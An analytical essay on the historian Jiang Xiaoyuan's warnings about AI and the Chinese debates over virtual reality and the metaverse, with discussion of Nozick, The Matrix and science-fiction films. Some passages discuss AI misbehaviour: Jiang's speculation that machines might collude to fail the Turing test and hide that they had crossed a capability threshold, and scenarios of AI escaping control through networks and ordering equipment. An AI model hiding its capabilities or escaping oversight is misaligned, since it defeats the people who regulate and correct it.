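# Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings about virtual reality and artificial intelligence

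## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is, and what he argued about AI in a 2017 debate

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He accepts the label "technological pessimist", meaning someone who expects some technologies to do more harm than good and would stop those at the source. He has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could eventually destroy humanity. The strongest form of this warning concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Virtual reality (VR) means computer-generated surroundings that a person perceives and acts in as if present, today mostly through a headset. The fear about VR is that simulated experience could crowd out the rest of life, even if nobody died.

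In 2017 Jiang headed his university's institute for the history and culture of science. He told 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), a Shanghai news site, that he and his colleague Mu Yunqiu began studying science fiction as part of the history of science, and came to the British journal *Nature* through the stories it prints. Their papers began to appear in the university's journal in 2013 and grew into a book on *Nature* and a century of science fiction. The stories also led them to the impact factor, a score that ranks journals by how often other papers cite them. In *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！*, a public lecture whose title urges Chinese academics to stop kneeling before that score, Jiang (2017) recalled that a paper in *Nature* could once earn its author a bonus of 250,000 to 300,000 yuan. He has also published this research in *Dushu*, a magazine for educated general readers, and in scholarly journals.

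Jiang and Mu also translated an anthology of the *Nature* stories, about ten of which deal with AI. Most of those end badly or absurdly. In Liu Liyuan's *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (2015), a newspaper article on whether intelligent robots will surpass people, Jiang concluded from the stories that Western writers and scientists seem to have an unwritten understanding that fiction should question research and imagine where it could go wrong. Others in the article doubted that machines could ever overtake their makers. Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, said that software does not think and that a person always has to write it. Jiang answered that no theorem stops a created thing from surpassing its creator, and that clever children surpass their parents all the time. He said that nobody can predict breakthroughs and that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence could be short,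 with forecasts running from two years to thirty, but he did not claim that machines would surpass people soon.

### The debate of July 2017

On 8 July 2017, Jiang joined three other professors for a debate in Shanghai in front of more than 300 people. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, gave the main lecture. The other two were Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist who led the discussion. *人工智能* (2017), the transcript, appeared in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报). Its headline sets Jiang and Yu against the two scientists, which is roughly how the talk went.

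The debate's timing helped fill the hall. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 in May. In late June, the investor Kai-Fu Lee had argued in the New York Times that the greatest present threat from AI was its effect on the world economy and the balance of power between countries. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), an article in a Chinese science journal, used Lee's column as a starting point and described opinion on AI as split between two poles.

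Wei argued for calm in his lecture, which 文汇报 (2017) printed a day after the discussion. He reviewed seventy years of predictions and found that most had failed or come true very late. He also gave the audience an old school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage if they have 10 heads and 30 legs between them. Wei said a computer could solve the equations at once but was bound to break down if given the puzzle in words. Language models now solve such puzzles routinely. That doesn't make Jiang right about extinction, but his caution about unpredictable breakthroughs has held up better than Wei's example.

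### From lost jobs to lost control

Jiang began with factory robots. He said China led the world in using them, and that large numbers of workers might lose their jobs before society had prepared for it. He proposed that local governments consider robots that bring better production technology, but not encourage those whose only benefit is a lower wage bill.

Jiang's larger argument responded to the experts' standard reassurance that new technology creates new jobs as it destroys old ones. He pointed out that the same experts also say AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs. If those include the new jobs, the reassurance fails and mass unemployment follows. He thought mass unemployment was bound to make society irreversibly unstable, and that AI might even end up destroying humanity.

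The first step is the best of the three. It shows that anyone who offers new jobs as the answer has to explain why people would do them better or more cheaply than a machine. It does not prove that no new work will appear, since an estimate about today's jobs gives little direct evidence about jobs nobody has invented yet.

Jiang gave a reason for the second step when a personnel manager in the audience described a solar-panel plant in Hangzhou where robot arms had cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80. Wei called such losses the growing pains of an industry in transition, and noted that many factories run short of workers around the Spring Festival, when migrant workers go home. Jiang granted that people without jobs might live comfortably or do creative work. But he said they would also have unlimited time to build up discontent, and he doubted that existing institutions and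 morals could hold up in a society where most people do not work. This worry is reasonable, but "irreversible" is a strong word for it. Jiang gave no example of a society that unemployment had damaged beyond repair, and he did not discuss how much shared income or shorter hours might help.

The last step, from an unstable society to the destruction of humanity, has almost no support. An unstable society might collapse or go to war with itself, but people would be doing the damage. For AI to destroy humanity, machines would have to get out of control, or people would have to turn them on each other. Jiang did explain how the first might happen, but his explanation doesn't depend on unemployment. In Liu's article he noted that the writer Isaac Asimov had imagined a limit on robots, because a brain inside a man-sized body can only be so large. A robot connected to the internet escapes that limit.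 If such a system began to act on its own, people might not notice until it was too late. Jiang therefore made two separate arguments, one about work and one about control, and a person could accept either without the other.

### The tiger that is still small

Yu suggested that survival was the highest principle for any human society, and that an AI that wiped people out would violate it. Lin was not sure that would happen, and gave a 50 per cent chance that we would destroy AIs and a 50 per cent chance that they would destroy us. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone would want to build them. He also rejected the usual picture of science as a double-edged sword. He argued that the harmful edge was growing faster than the useful one, so some technologies had to be stopped at the source.

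Jiang then asked Wei what he thought he could do about a problem mentioned in his slides, that nobody knows whom to hold guilty when a driverless car causes an accident. Wei replied that researchers still understood such dangers poorly and would go on pushing the technology forward. When Jiang asked whether he saw no problem in that, Wei agreed that there was one and gave an example. Cameras on cars confuse traffic lights with other red and green things, so an engineer might have each car look up the state of the light on a website instead. Anyone who hacked the site could then cause a crash, but an engineer who had never tried the idea would still want to try it.

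Jiang responded with a Chinese saying that warns against rearing a tiger that will later bring disaster. He compared people who work on AI to people who rear a tiger and tell themselves it is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the danger first and then decide whether to keep a tiger at all. Wei replied that as long as a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think mostly about whether something can be done.

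The tiger comparison works as a point about timing. A small tiger is easier to refuse than a large one, and a technology is easier to refuse before factories and armies depend on it. But the comparison assumes that AI will grow into something dangerous. People know from long experience that tiger cubs do, whereas Wei and Lin were not persuaded that AI would. The comparison supports a weaker claim, that someone should investigate the question while AI is still at an early stage. Wei's candour about the traffic lights suggests that few engineers in 2017 saw this as their job.

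Lin instead held the people who use science responsible for its harms, not the scientists who produce it. When a journalist pressed him, he added that humanity had survived its weapons of mass destruction so far, and that species had died out because their environment changed, never through their own doing. The history of other species offers little reassurance, since none of them could build weapons or thinking machines. His point about users is stronger, because the same image-recognition program can serve a clinic or a police state. But it doesn't answer the argument about control, in which the system causes harm that none of its users wanted.

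Wei offered the only concrete safeguard of the afternoon. He said legislators could restrict AI as they had restricted cloning, by letting researchers imitate calculation, reasoning and memory but not consciousness. In response, Lin said he expected conscious robots to become a major line of research, with every country putting large sums into it. Jiang repeated a suggestion he had made two years earlier, that ill-intentioned machines might secretly agree to fail the Turing test so as not to alarm anyone. A machine passes this test if a human judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Jiang's suggestion is pure speculation, and the test measures imitation of a person rather than consciousness, but it still has some force as an objection to Wei. A law that takes effect at a certain threshold needs a way to detect the threshold, and a capable system could have reasons to hide that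 it had crossed it. Wei's proposal also has a gap that neither he nor Jiang raised, since a machine might be dangerous without being conscious.

### Stopped at the source, or unavoidable?

Lin's most effective reply was that if China stopped developing AI, American and British scientists would carry on faster, and China would be back where it was a century ago, backward and open to attack. Jiang conceded the point, saying, "If we don't do it, others will." He cited Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously because Nazi Germany might build one. Late in life, Einstein signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang's interpretation was that Einstein had come to see the bomb as an evil that circumstances had forced on him.

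Jiang then placed AI in a scheme from his new book, 今天让科学做什么 (roughly, *What Should We Have Science Do Today?*), which sorts science and technology into four classes. On stage he described two of them, contested work that is unnecessary and contested work that a country now has no choice but to do. He put AI in the second. His example was military AI, which he said Americans were pursuing most eagerly. He said that if China built it too, it should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite.

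This is in tension with the tiger comparison, because Jiang wants dangerous technologies stopped at the source but puts the one he fears most among those that nobody can safely stop. The two positions are consistent if "stop at the source" applies only to contested and unnecessary technologies, and if "no choice" describes a trap he doesn't approve of. The Einstein story points to that reading. So does the rule about factory robots, which would discourage a use of AI that foreign competition doesn't force on anyone.

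Jiang's nuclear comparison holds for military AI that its owners control, but not for AI that escapes their control. A country builds its own bomb to deter a rival from using one, and this works because each government controls its own weapons. An AI that escapes control threatens every country, including the one that built it, and a country cannot deter it by having an AI of its own. If Jiang is right that AI may destroy humanity, rivalry explains why countries will build it anyway, but it does not make any of them safe. For that, the rivals would need an agreement, which is what the older Einstein wanted for the bomb. Jiang described Einstein's position but did not propose such an agreement for AI.

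### Two fires, and no third

During the discussion, Yu recalled Jiang saying earlier that humanity is playing with the two most dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. The image comes from Yu's recollection, but the idea is certainly Jiang's, since he calls AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans are doing in Liu's article. Both statements predate ChatGPT, so they show his view in 2015 and 2017, which may have changed since.

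Virtual reality is on neither list. The debate came closest to it in the audience questions, which Wenhui Daily printed with Wei's lecture. One listener asked about an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which the minds of the dead live on in an artificial world. Lin and Wei replied that they doubted anyone could transfer a mind, and the page includes no reply from Jiang. Another listener asked whether people and machines might merge and evolve together. Jiang replied that people know who they are through their memories, and that implanted memories are among the first things advocates of merging discuss. Someone with implanted memories might no longer know who he was, he said, and others might control his thinking. He called this merely a gentle form of elimination.

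That fear differs from fears of unemployment or runaway machines because the people in this scenario go on living. It is also not yet a fear of virtual reality, because a headset changes what its wearer sees and hears for an hour or two, and the wearer still remembers his ordinary life and so knows which world he came from.

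## Virtual reality and the metaverse: could simulated life replace real life?

The fear of virtual reality is that people will prefer a simulated world to the real one, which they can do even when they know it is artificial. In China, the argument intensified in late 2021 over the metaverse, a shared and lasting virtual world in which people would work, trade and socialise. The word comes from Neal Stephenson's 1992 novel *Snow Crash*, and it became a business slogan when Mark Zuckerberg renamed his company from Facebook to Meta in October 2021.

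Jiang's position on whether simulated life could replace real life is unknown. Searches for his writing on VR and the metaverse found nothing, but they matched his name poorly, and he may well have written about both. It is also unclear whether he would rank VR beside or below AI and biotechnology, his "two fires", or treat it as something AI might use.

Jiang has argued with Liu Cixin, author of the novel *The Three-Body Problem* and the central writer in the Chinese dispute over VR. A Russian collection of Liu's essays, *Взгляд со звёзд* (2024, roughly *A View from the Stars*), includes a dialogue headed "Why are people worth saving? Liu Cixin versus Jiang Xiaoyuan". Both men have warned about where technology could lead, but the heading presents them as opponents and its question is about the worth of humanity, so it is not evidence that Jiang shares Liu's opinions on VR.

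### Decline without an attacker

The worry about VR is roughly that virtual worlds will become more rewarding than ordinary life, and people will put less into work, family and exploration. Eventually too few people would do the things a society depends on, and it would decay even though no machine had attacked anyone.

As far as anyone can show, none of these steps is Jiang's. The first appears as a question in a long essay in Xinmin Weekly (2021), a Shanghai news magazine, which credits it only to a professor of Chinese at Fudan University. The professor is almost certainly Yan Feng, because whole passages recur in an essay on the road to the metaverse that Yan (2022) published under his own name in Wenhui Daily a few weeks later, and a Chinese science newspaper described him as a Fudan professor in January 2026. Yan is an enthusiast who owns almost every headset on the market, but in Xinmin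 Weekly he asked why people would go on putting up with queues and traffic jams if they could shop, work, study, see a doctor and fall in love in a virtual world, with more freedom and more fun. He suggested that they might keep their bodies as basic hardware and spend their energy on the software.

Part of the second step comes from Liang Jianzhang, co-founder of the travel company Ctrip. Xinmin Weekly reported his warning that the metaverse could produce all kinds of pleasure cheaply and even substitute for family affection and romantic love. Liu was concerned about exploration.

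Jiang's fear of discontent among the jobless, from the Wenhui Daily debate, also bears on the second step. The people in this story give up work because they have found something better. A sufficiently absorbing virtual world would presumably relieve discontent, so the two fears partly undercut each other. If the worry about VR is right, a jobless population might be too well entertained to tear its society apart. But if idle people stay angry whatever entertainment they have, virtual life is less absorbing than the worry assumes. Someone could hold both fears, but would have to explain which people will be angry and which content.

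The decline also calls for a different response than an AI that escapes control would. When a machine attacks people, nearly everyone wants to stop it, and the difficulty is noticing in time and having the means. Someone who spends ten hours a day in a virtual world may not want anyone to intervene. There is also no obvious moment to step in, because no single evening in a headset does a society much damage. But a slow decline, unlike extinction, leaves people alive to change their minds. That seems to me a good reason to rank extinction as the greater danger, even if decline is more likely.

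People could also withdraw from life without a headset, by letting AI do their thinking. At a science-writing forum in Beijing in March 2026, the investor Mi Lei asked Liu whether handing mental work to AI was evolution or degeneration. Liu said people might first hand over repetitive and less important tasks and powers, then gradually more important decisions, until AI had taken over a large part of what people do. This scenario lies somewhere between the other two, since control passes to machines, as in Jiang's warning, but people give it up gradually, for convenience.

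### Would people plug in?

The first step depends on people choosing a good enough simulation over their own lives. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known reason to doubt this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine, a device that gives its users any experience they want. Ogasawara, a scholar at Fukuoka University, observes that this is one of the thought experiments philosophers cite most often when they write about film.

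A person connected to Nozick's machine floats in a tank and believes he is writing a great novel or making a friend. If experience were all that mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a lifetime of the best experiences. But Nozick expected his readers to refuse. He concluded that we also want to do things, not just feel as if we had, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people did not make.

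People may also refuse because they are attached to the life they already have. Suppose a stranger tells you that your present life, family and job included, is a simulation, and offers to disconnect you. If you cared most about contact with reality, the choice would be easy. Anyone who hesitates is giving some weight to the familiar, and the same attachment may explain part of the reluctance to plug in. The original refusal is therefore much weaker evidence that people value reality than it first appears. Hesitating to disconnect doesn't show that reality is unimportant to them, though, because they could simply be afraid of what is outside.

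People's attachment to the familiar is only a temporary reassurance about VR. It may keep today's adults in the ordinary world, since that is the world they know, but a child who grows up with half her friends in a virtual world will be attached to a different kind of life.

Nozick's choice also differs from any that a headset owner faces. His subject decides once, with full information, how to spend years of his life. People take up games and social media an evening at a time, without ever being asked whether they want to live there. Someone who would readily refuse the machine could still gradually come to spend most of his waking hours in something like it. So the thought experiment doesn't predict much about behaviour, but it is more useful for asking whether anything would be lost if everyone in the virtual world were happy.

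David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, thinks less would be lost than Nozick's readers tend to suppose. Interviewed by video call for Prospect's *Where simulation ends and reality begins* (2022), he said he was seeing his interviewer perfectly well, though some conservative philosophers would say he saw only a pattern of pixels. If Chalmers is right, a friendship through headsets can be a real friendship, and a shared virtual world has much of what Nozick found missing from the machine. People there really do things to and for each other, and they can be brave or unkind.

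The presence of other people also makes the first step of the worry less certain. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *If the Metaverse Becomes an Ontological Event* (2022) that the metaverse cannot escape the fundamental problems of human life, because its participants are still human beings from the real world. They bring politics, capital and ideology with them. A metaverse full of real people would therefore have its own snobs, swindlers and bosses, and might not be more rewarding than life outside.

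A private world built around one user could leave all of them out. It would also leave out the company, which makes it much more like Nozick's machine. Xinmin Weekly quoted a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu who noted that in Liu's fiction a single person can own an entire virtual universe. The user compared Zuckerberg's metaverse to a single-celled paramecium and Liu's virtual universe to a modern human. I think the worry is strongest for private worlds, but most of the debate in 2021 was about shared ones.

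### Liu Cixin and his critics

Liu's best-known statement on the subject is that if humanity achieves a highly lifelike VR world before it becomes a spacefaring civilisation, the result will be a disaster. Xinmin Weekly reports the line second-hand, through You Jianzhou, a researcher with a doctorate from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had ended a popular-science piece with it. Liu had earlier described two roads for humanity, one leading to the stars and the other into virtual reality. He joked about the same idea in 2018, when he received an American award named after Arthur C. Clarke, saying that he had been promised the stars and had got only Facebook. In his acceptance speech he also said that imagination might be the only advantage people have left once AI is more intelligent than they are.

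When Facebook's founder took up the metaverse three years later, people remembered the joke. A popular question on Zhihu was what to make of Liu's claim that the metaverse would lead humanity down a dead end. Liu denied making the claim, telling China Youth Daily in January 2022 that he had never commented on the metaverse, did not know much about it and saw nothing new in it. His documented criticism concerns lifelike VR and which technology comes first, and is narrower than the criticism that circulated under his name.

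Yan wrote in Xinmin Weekly that people who fear the metaverse will destroy humanity borrow Liu's argument that easy virtual pleasures weaken the will to explore. But according to Yan, Liu does not oppose VR itself and considers it necessary for space exploration, because it lets people do most of the work without risking their lives. Yan's example was Liu's story 黄金原野 (*Fields of Gold*), in which an astronaut is stranded on a distant ship. Hundreds of millions of people on Earth keep her company through VR and come to care about her so much that governments pay for a more powerful ship to rescue her.

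The story shows that Liu can imagine VR helping exploration, which corrects an oversimplified reading of him. But it is weak evidence about what VR would do, because a novelist can make the audience as generous as the plot requires. A real audience of that size might just as easily watch the astronaut for a month and then lose interest.

Yan argued more broadly that the virtual and the real have never been separate. In his view, the metaverse began with the first cave paintings, every art has something of it, and computer networks are a more concrete version. In Xinmin Weekly, he answered the objection that nobody can eat braised pork in the metaverse by saying that people can eat pork while building the metaverse, and that meetings in Meta's virtual office create value that pays for the pork.

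The office example is the stronger of the two arguments. People can work in a headset, so hours spent in virtual worlds are not necessarily lost to society. The argument from art is weaker because Yan himself says that the new technology, unlike the older arts, lets people enter the imagined world. In Wenhui Daily he described the magic mirror in the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* as an early device for doing this, but the example counts against him. He left out that the mirror kills its user, Jia Rui, who enters it again and again to be with the woman he desires.

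Yan conceded in the same essay that the fear of people sinking into virtual worlds is not baseless, since any technology can make people dependent on it. As a remedy, he proposed building more connections between virtual and real life. This would help someone whose virtual life had cut them off from work or friends. It could also make virtual worlds harder to avoid, because once colleagues and friends meet in headsets, anyone who stays out misses those meetings.

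You Jianzhou took a different view. He called the pleasures of VR short-lived and the stars a permanent pursuit, but noted that people had been moving into the digital world for decades while space programmes carried on. Every generation wants quick pleasures, he told *Xinmin Weekly*, but also produces some people who look to the stars. An essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2023) gives his point some support, describing two migrations that a small elite longed for between 2021 and 2023, one to other planets and one into virtual worlds. Richard Branson flew on his own company's spacecraft in July 2021, three months before Facebook became Meta.

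This is a much better answer to Liu than to Liang. A space programme needs a few thousand capable people and the money to pay them, so it can survive even if most people spend their evenings in virtual reality. But if most people found virtual partners easier than real ones, a determined minority could not have enough children to make up for the rest. Liang's worry is therefore more serious, and neither Yan nor You said much about it.

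You also questioned why anyone was posing a choice between the stars and VR. Zuckerberg had bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, and by You's figures in Xinmin Weekly it held more than 75 per cent of the world market for standalone headsets. In You's view, talk of the metaverse as humanity's future was a way of selling them. He may be right about the motive, and if so, the pessimists were helping to promote the headsets. But even if a company exaggerates how soon its product will change the world, the product may still do so eventually.

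Other Chinese writers treated the metaverse as something to govern. In *From Virtual Reality to Metaverse*, Zeng and Bao (2022) asked what its dangers were and how to manage them responsibly, and proposed governing the real and virtual worlds together. They described the metaverse as a convergence of many technologies, including AI, VR and blockchain. If they are right, fears of AI and of virtual life are partly fears of the same system. In *The Philosophical Basis of the Metaverse and Its Ethical Issues*, Chen (2023) made the priority of the real world a basic principle and derived a duty of harmlessness from it. A state-run think tank had more immediate concerns, warning of political and social problems and calling for government regulation, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese state-owned think tank flags national security risks of metaverse*.

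### Headsets and hours

Yan thought the metaverse was inevitable and only its form was undecided. Jiang had said something similar about AI in 2017, on the grounds that other countries would build it. Yan expected the metaverse because people want virtual worlds and the market will supply them. A government could resist consumer demand more easily than foreign competition, since going without entertainment headsets does not leave a country open to attack. China's government chose to promote VR. In November 2022, Lu (2022) reported in an electronics-industry newspaper that five ministries had set 2026 targets of a VR industry worth more than 350 billion yuan and sales of more than 25 million devices.

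Lu put worldwide headset shipments at 2.33 million for the second quarter of 2022, a low starting point. At that rate, the whole world would have needed nearly eleven quarters to buy as many devices as the Chinese plan called for. Shipments are also a poor measure of use, since an unused headset counts the same as one that somebody wears all day.

Yan had seen virtual reality disappoint people before. His first headset, a 2013 Oculus developer kit, cost 300 dollars and spread a 1280-by-800 screen across both eyes, so he could see the individual pixels. The picture lagged 60 milliseconds behind his movements, which tended to make users dizzy. Enthusiasm peaked in 2016, collapsed, and recovered from about 2019 as headsets became wireless. At the end of 2021 he still found headsets too heavy and their content too limited. He called most of the excitement hype, and in Xinmin Weekly he put a mainstream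 metaverse at least five to ten years away, which meant December 2026 at the earliest.

Speculation in the metaverse began before the technology was ready. Xinmin Weekly reported that someone listed a virtual island home for 999,900 yuan on 虹宇宙 (Honnverse), a Chinese metaverse product that was still in testing. China Youth Daily described a new trade of designing faces for avatars, with income of up to 50,000 yuan a month. The island was a speculative asset and the designers had found a new kind of job in the real world, so neither figure shows anyone abandoning real life.

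Time is a better measure than money, and the most interesting figure here is for internet use in general. Ma Tianyi, co-author of a book promoting the metaverse, wrote on the same Wenhui Daily page as Yan that people once feared the internet would keep everyone from working. He said the average person now spends nearly six hours a day online, but only a minority are addicted, while the rest order meals and do their jobs there. He gave no source for either claim. If he is right, a society can keep working even when people spend long hours in a digital world, which counts against the last step of the worry.

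The same figure also suggests that the first step is easier than Liu assumed. He feared what would happen once virtual worlds became highly lifelike. But people reached six hours a day on ordinary screens that weren't lifelike at all, and You expected many to keep losing themselves in phones and computers even if nobody ever built a metaverse.

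## The Matrix and other films: what they can and cannot show

The simulation in *The Matrix*, the Wachowskis' 1999 film, is far more lifelike than anything a headset can produce, and almost nobody in it chose to enter. In the film, intelligent machines have defeated the humans who built them and keep nearly everyone in pods, wired to a simulation of an ordinary city in the late 1990s. The captives believe they have jobs and apartments there. Neo, a programmer, learns the truth from a rebel called Morpheus, leaves the simulation and joins the war against the machines.

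In *The Matrix*, AI and VR form a single danger because AI takes control and VR keeps people too content to take it back. But this connection depends on the machines needing live humans, whom they harvest for bioelectrical energy. That premise is weak, since a human body gives off no more energy than its food contains, and the machines would do better to burn the food. If they had no use for people, they would have no reason to entertain them. The two technologies form a single danger only if whoever is in charge wants people alive and quiet, which is at least as true of a human dictator as of a machine.

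The columnist was more interested in the film as a puzzle about whether anyone can know what is real. A critic in Wenhui Daily (2015) also took it as a warning about technology, and asked whether science is a blessing or a shackle. The puzzle would be just as hard if well-meaning scientists ran the simulation, but the warning depends on people having made their own captors. In *Jupiter Ascending*, a later Wachowski film, humans are again livestock, but aliens own them, and the critic complained that most of the reflection on technology had gone.

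It is unclear how Jiang would use *The Matrix*, because a short search found nothing he has written about it. He has probably discussed the film in print, though, since he wrote a guide to science fiction films, 江晓原科幻电影指南, and it would be odd for such a guide to leave it out. The reporter Wang Xiaoli (2017) compiled an article from the guide.

### Cypher's steak

Cypher, one of the rebels, wants to go back into the Matrix after nine years outside it. He meets Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, for dinner in a simulated restaurant. He knows that his steak doesn't exist and that the Matrix makes his brain perceive it as juicy, but he says that after nine years he has realized that ignorance is bliss. He agrees to betray his companions in return for a comfortable life inside the simulation, and he asks to remember nothing.

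Ogasawara contrasts this with Neo's choice. Neo is already connected to the machines when he decides to leave, and he has almost no idea what he is choosing. He wants the truth and accepts it even though it is terrible. Cypher has lived in both worlds, so he is much closer to a person deciding whether to enter Nozick's experience machine. He chooses the simulation, which Nozick expected people to refuse.

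Cypher is fictional, so his decision is not evidence of what real people would do. He is also a poor test of what viewers value. They may despise him for betraying his friends rather than for preferring a simulated steak, and his real world is a ruined planet where he is at war. A character with a decent life who harms nobody by plugging in would be a fairer test.

Cypher's request to forget is more revealing, because it suggests that even he cares whether his life is real. If only the taste of the steak mattered to him, he could enjoy it while knowing it was simulated, as he does at dinner. He seems to expect that knowledge to spoil his enjoyment over a lifetime. But he may just want to forget the war, or what he did to his friends.

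### How Jiang argues from a film

In Liu Liyuan's 2015 article on whether robots will surpass people, Jiang also discussed *Lucy* (2014), in which a drug lets a woman use more and more of her brain until she has almost unlimited powers. He acknowledged that the film is about a human brain, but said Lucy's development illustrates exactly how strong AI, meaning AI at about the human level, would turn into superintelligence. He reasoned that knowledge expands very fast once it crosses a certain line. He thought any loss of control would begin with strong AI and be complete by the superintelligence stage.

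*Lucy* makes this idea easy to picture but gives no reason to believe it. The filmmakers chose the speed of her transformation, and the premise depends on the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The reasons appear elsewhere in Liu's article. Stephen Hawking feared that an AI at the human level could redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. The futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that such a machine would combine human intelligence with a computer's speed, memory and ability to share knowledge. Objections to Jiang's conclusion should address these arguments rather than the film.

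Jiang used *Eagle Eye*, a thriller in which a computer system works through networked cameras, and the television series *Person of Interest* to argue more specifically that a dangerous AI would not need a robot body. It could take over thousands of computers, and it could order any equipment it needed and have it assembled. This is a better use of fiction, because the claim is about what is possible and each step can be checked. For example, online shops accept orders from anyone with a means of payment.

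The *Nature* stories that Jiang translated with Mu Yunqiu are weaker evidence than they first appear. Liu inferred from their gloomy endings that worries about AI seemed to have some basis. But Jiang thought that Western writers question research by unwritten custom, and he added that the *Nature* writers follow the genre's current fashion. If so, they would have written gloomy endings whether or not AI was dangerous. The stories can still be useful as a list of things to check.

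In his book reviews, Jiang also connects plots to scientific arguments, much as he used *Lucy* to discuss the debate about superintelligence. Reviewing a novel by Wang Jinkang in which God turns out to be an alien, Jiang (2012) discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens if they exist. One proposed answer is that Earth is a kind of zoo, which an advanced civilisation leaves alone so that humans can evolve undisturbed.

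Jiang also gave Liu a real example, a program on his computer that learned a board game by studying expert play on the internet, until he was winning fewer than 20 per cent of his games against it. Then he found an opening from the Ming dynasty that the online databases lacked, and his success rate rose to 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this weakness with a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. Jiang said it would be frightening if the program came up with such a rule by itself, but admitted there was hardly any evidence of this happening. This example is more informative than *Lucy* because people can check whether a program has come up with such a rule by itself, which would support his fear.

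### Xu Yingjin's objection

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, thinks that films have badly misled the public about AI. If he is right, films are a bad place to start thinking about the subject. *The Deviation of Hermeneutics* (Xu, 2022) does not mention Jiang, *The Matrix* or *Lucy*, so it is not a reply to Jiang.

Xu blames the demands of drama for how films portray AI. A character in *Jurassic Park* can explain in a minute how scientists patched dinosaur DNA, but no audience would sit through five minutes on convolutional neural networks. Filmmakers therefore leave out how AI works and turn it into a character with a face and motives. As a result, Xu finds, audiences wrongly come to think that AI normally looks human, that it can survey the whole world like a god, and that it easily talks and feels as people do.

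According to Xu, the errors spread beyond the cinema and give the public needless hopes as well as needless panic. In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a face modelled on Audrey Hepburn's, though it was little more than a chatbot with speech software. Journalists described AlphaGo's victories as the defeat of humanity, though the program could only play Go. He also thinks that campaigners against autonomous weapons imagine something like the hunting drones in *Oblivion* and forget that human commanders would still choose the area and the targets.

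Xu doubted that existing methods could produce a program that talked as freely as the one in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his software. ChatGPT appeared three months after his article, and conversation of that kind is now ordinary, so the film was a better guide on this point than Xu was. His related point, that a machine can recognise happiness in a face without ever being happy, still holds. Jiang was less sure of this distinction and suggested that a sufficiently complex system might come to have emotions.

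Xu's argument against the all-seeing machine has a different weakness. He discusses VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot*, which decides to sacrifice some people for the good of the rest. In his account, VIKI divides the world's resources by the number of people and finds too little to go round. He objects that people also produce things, that populations age and shrink, and that nobody can ration survival from a neutral standpoint, since philosophers still disagree about far simpler dilemmas. These objections show that VIKI's plan is bad, but a computer that controls an army of robots can do enormous harm with a bad plan. Xu also says that he can hardly imagine any organisation wanting to build weapons wholly outside human control. Jiang's fear could come true without anyone wanting this, if people lost control of something they had built for another purpose.

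Jiang avoids the first of Xu's three errors, since the AIs he cites from *Eagle Eye* and *Person of Interest* have no human form. His use of *Lucy* is easier to criticize, because a viewer who remembers a woman acquiring godlike powers may well overestimate how much anyone knows about the path to superintelligence.

The best defence of Jiang's method is that a story can reveal a possibility, and what people could lose by it, without showing how likely it is. Wu Zhongliang (2024), an earthquake scientist in Beijing, observes that science fiction often works as a thought experiment or a constructed scenario. He takes two features of the aliens in *The Three-Body Problem*, that they read each other's thoughts directly and that their technology is very advanced, and asks whether the first could explain the second. His argument doesn't require the aliens to exist. Similarly, *Eagle Eye* can draw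 attention to networked cameras even if none of the events in its plot ever happen.

This defence has a limit, because people can take opposite lessons from one film. At the 2017 debate Wei Hui, the computer scientist who argued for calm, used two films to support his proposal that AI research should stop short of consciousness. They were *A.I.*, about a robot boy who never grows up and longs for his parents, and *I, Robot*, in which a company wants to destroy the only robot that dreams. But both robots are victims, so the films suggest at most that creating conscious machines could be cruel to them. The dreaming robot also helps to defeat VIKI, the computer that controls the other robots. Someone who saw *I, Robot* as a safety lesson might well object to that central control rather than to machine consciousness.

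### If the Matrix is a real world

*The Matrix* is also a version of an old thought experiment, the brain in a vat. A scientist keeps a brain alive without a body and feeds it signals from a simulated world, so that everything seems normal to it. The brain apparently has false beliefs about almost everything, and Neo does too. At the start of the film, he thinks he has hair and the year is 1999, but he is bald and floating in a pod in about 2199. Nobody can rule out being in the same position, so, the argument goes, nobody really knows that they have a body.

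Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that Neo's beliefs about his world are mostly true. If physicists discovered a layer of computation beneath electrons and quarks, they would conclude that tables are ultimately made of bits, not that tables don't exist. Similarly, people who believe that beings outside space and time created the universe, or that minds are separate from the physical world but interact with it, as Descartes thought, still believe in tables. Chalmers points out that all three ideas are true for someone who has always lived in a matrix, because a computation underlies his physical world, outsiders made it, and his mind is located outside it. His world is therefore real, though its underlying nature would surprise him. His word "hair" has always referred to simulated hair, so he is right to believe that he has hair.

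An obvious objection is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. Chalmers answers with two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics, with an element for every particle, could turn out to be what underlies real physics. The second is that if a computation could do this, it makes no difference how it runs or why someone built it. His answer depends mostly on the second principle, which anyone who thinks that a world's origin affects whether it is real will reject. The first principle may not fit the film, because machines that only needed to keep prisoners quiet could save a great deal of computation by simulating just what the prisoners were likely to notice.

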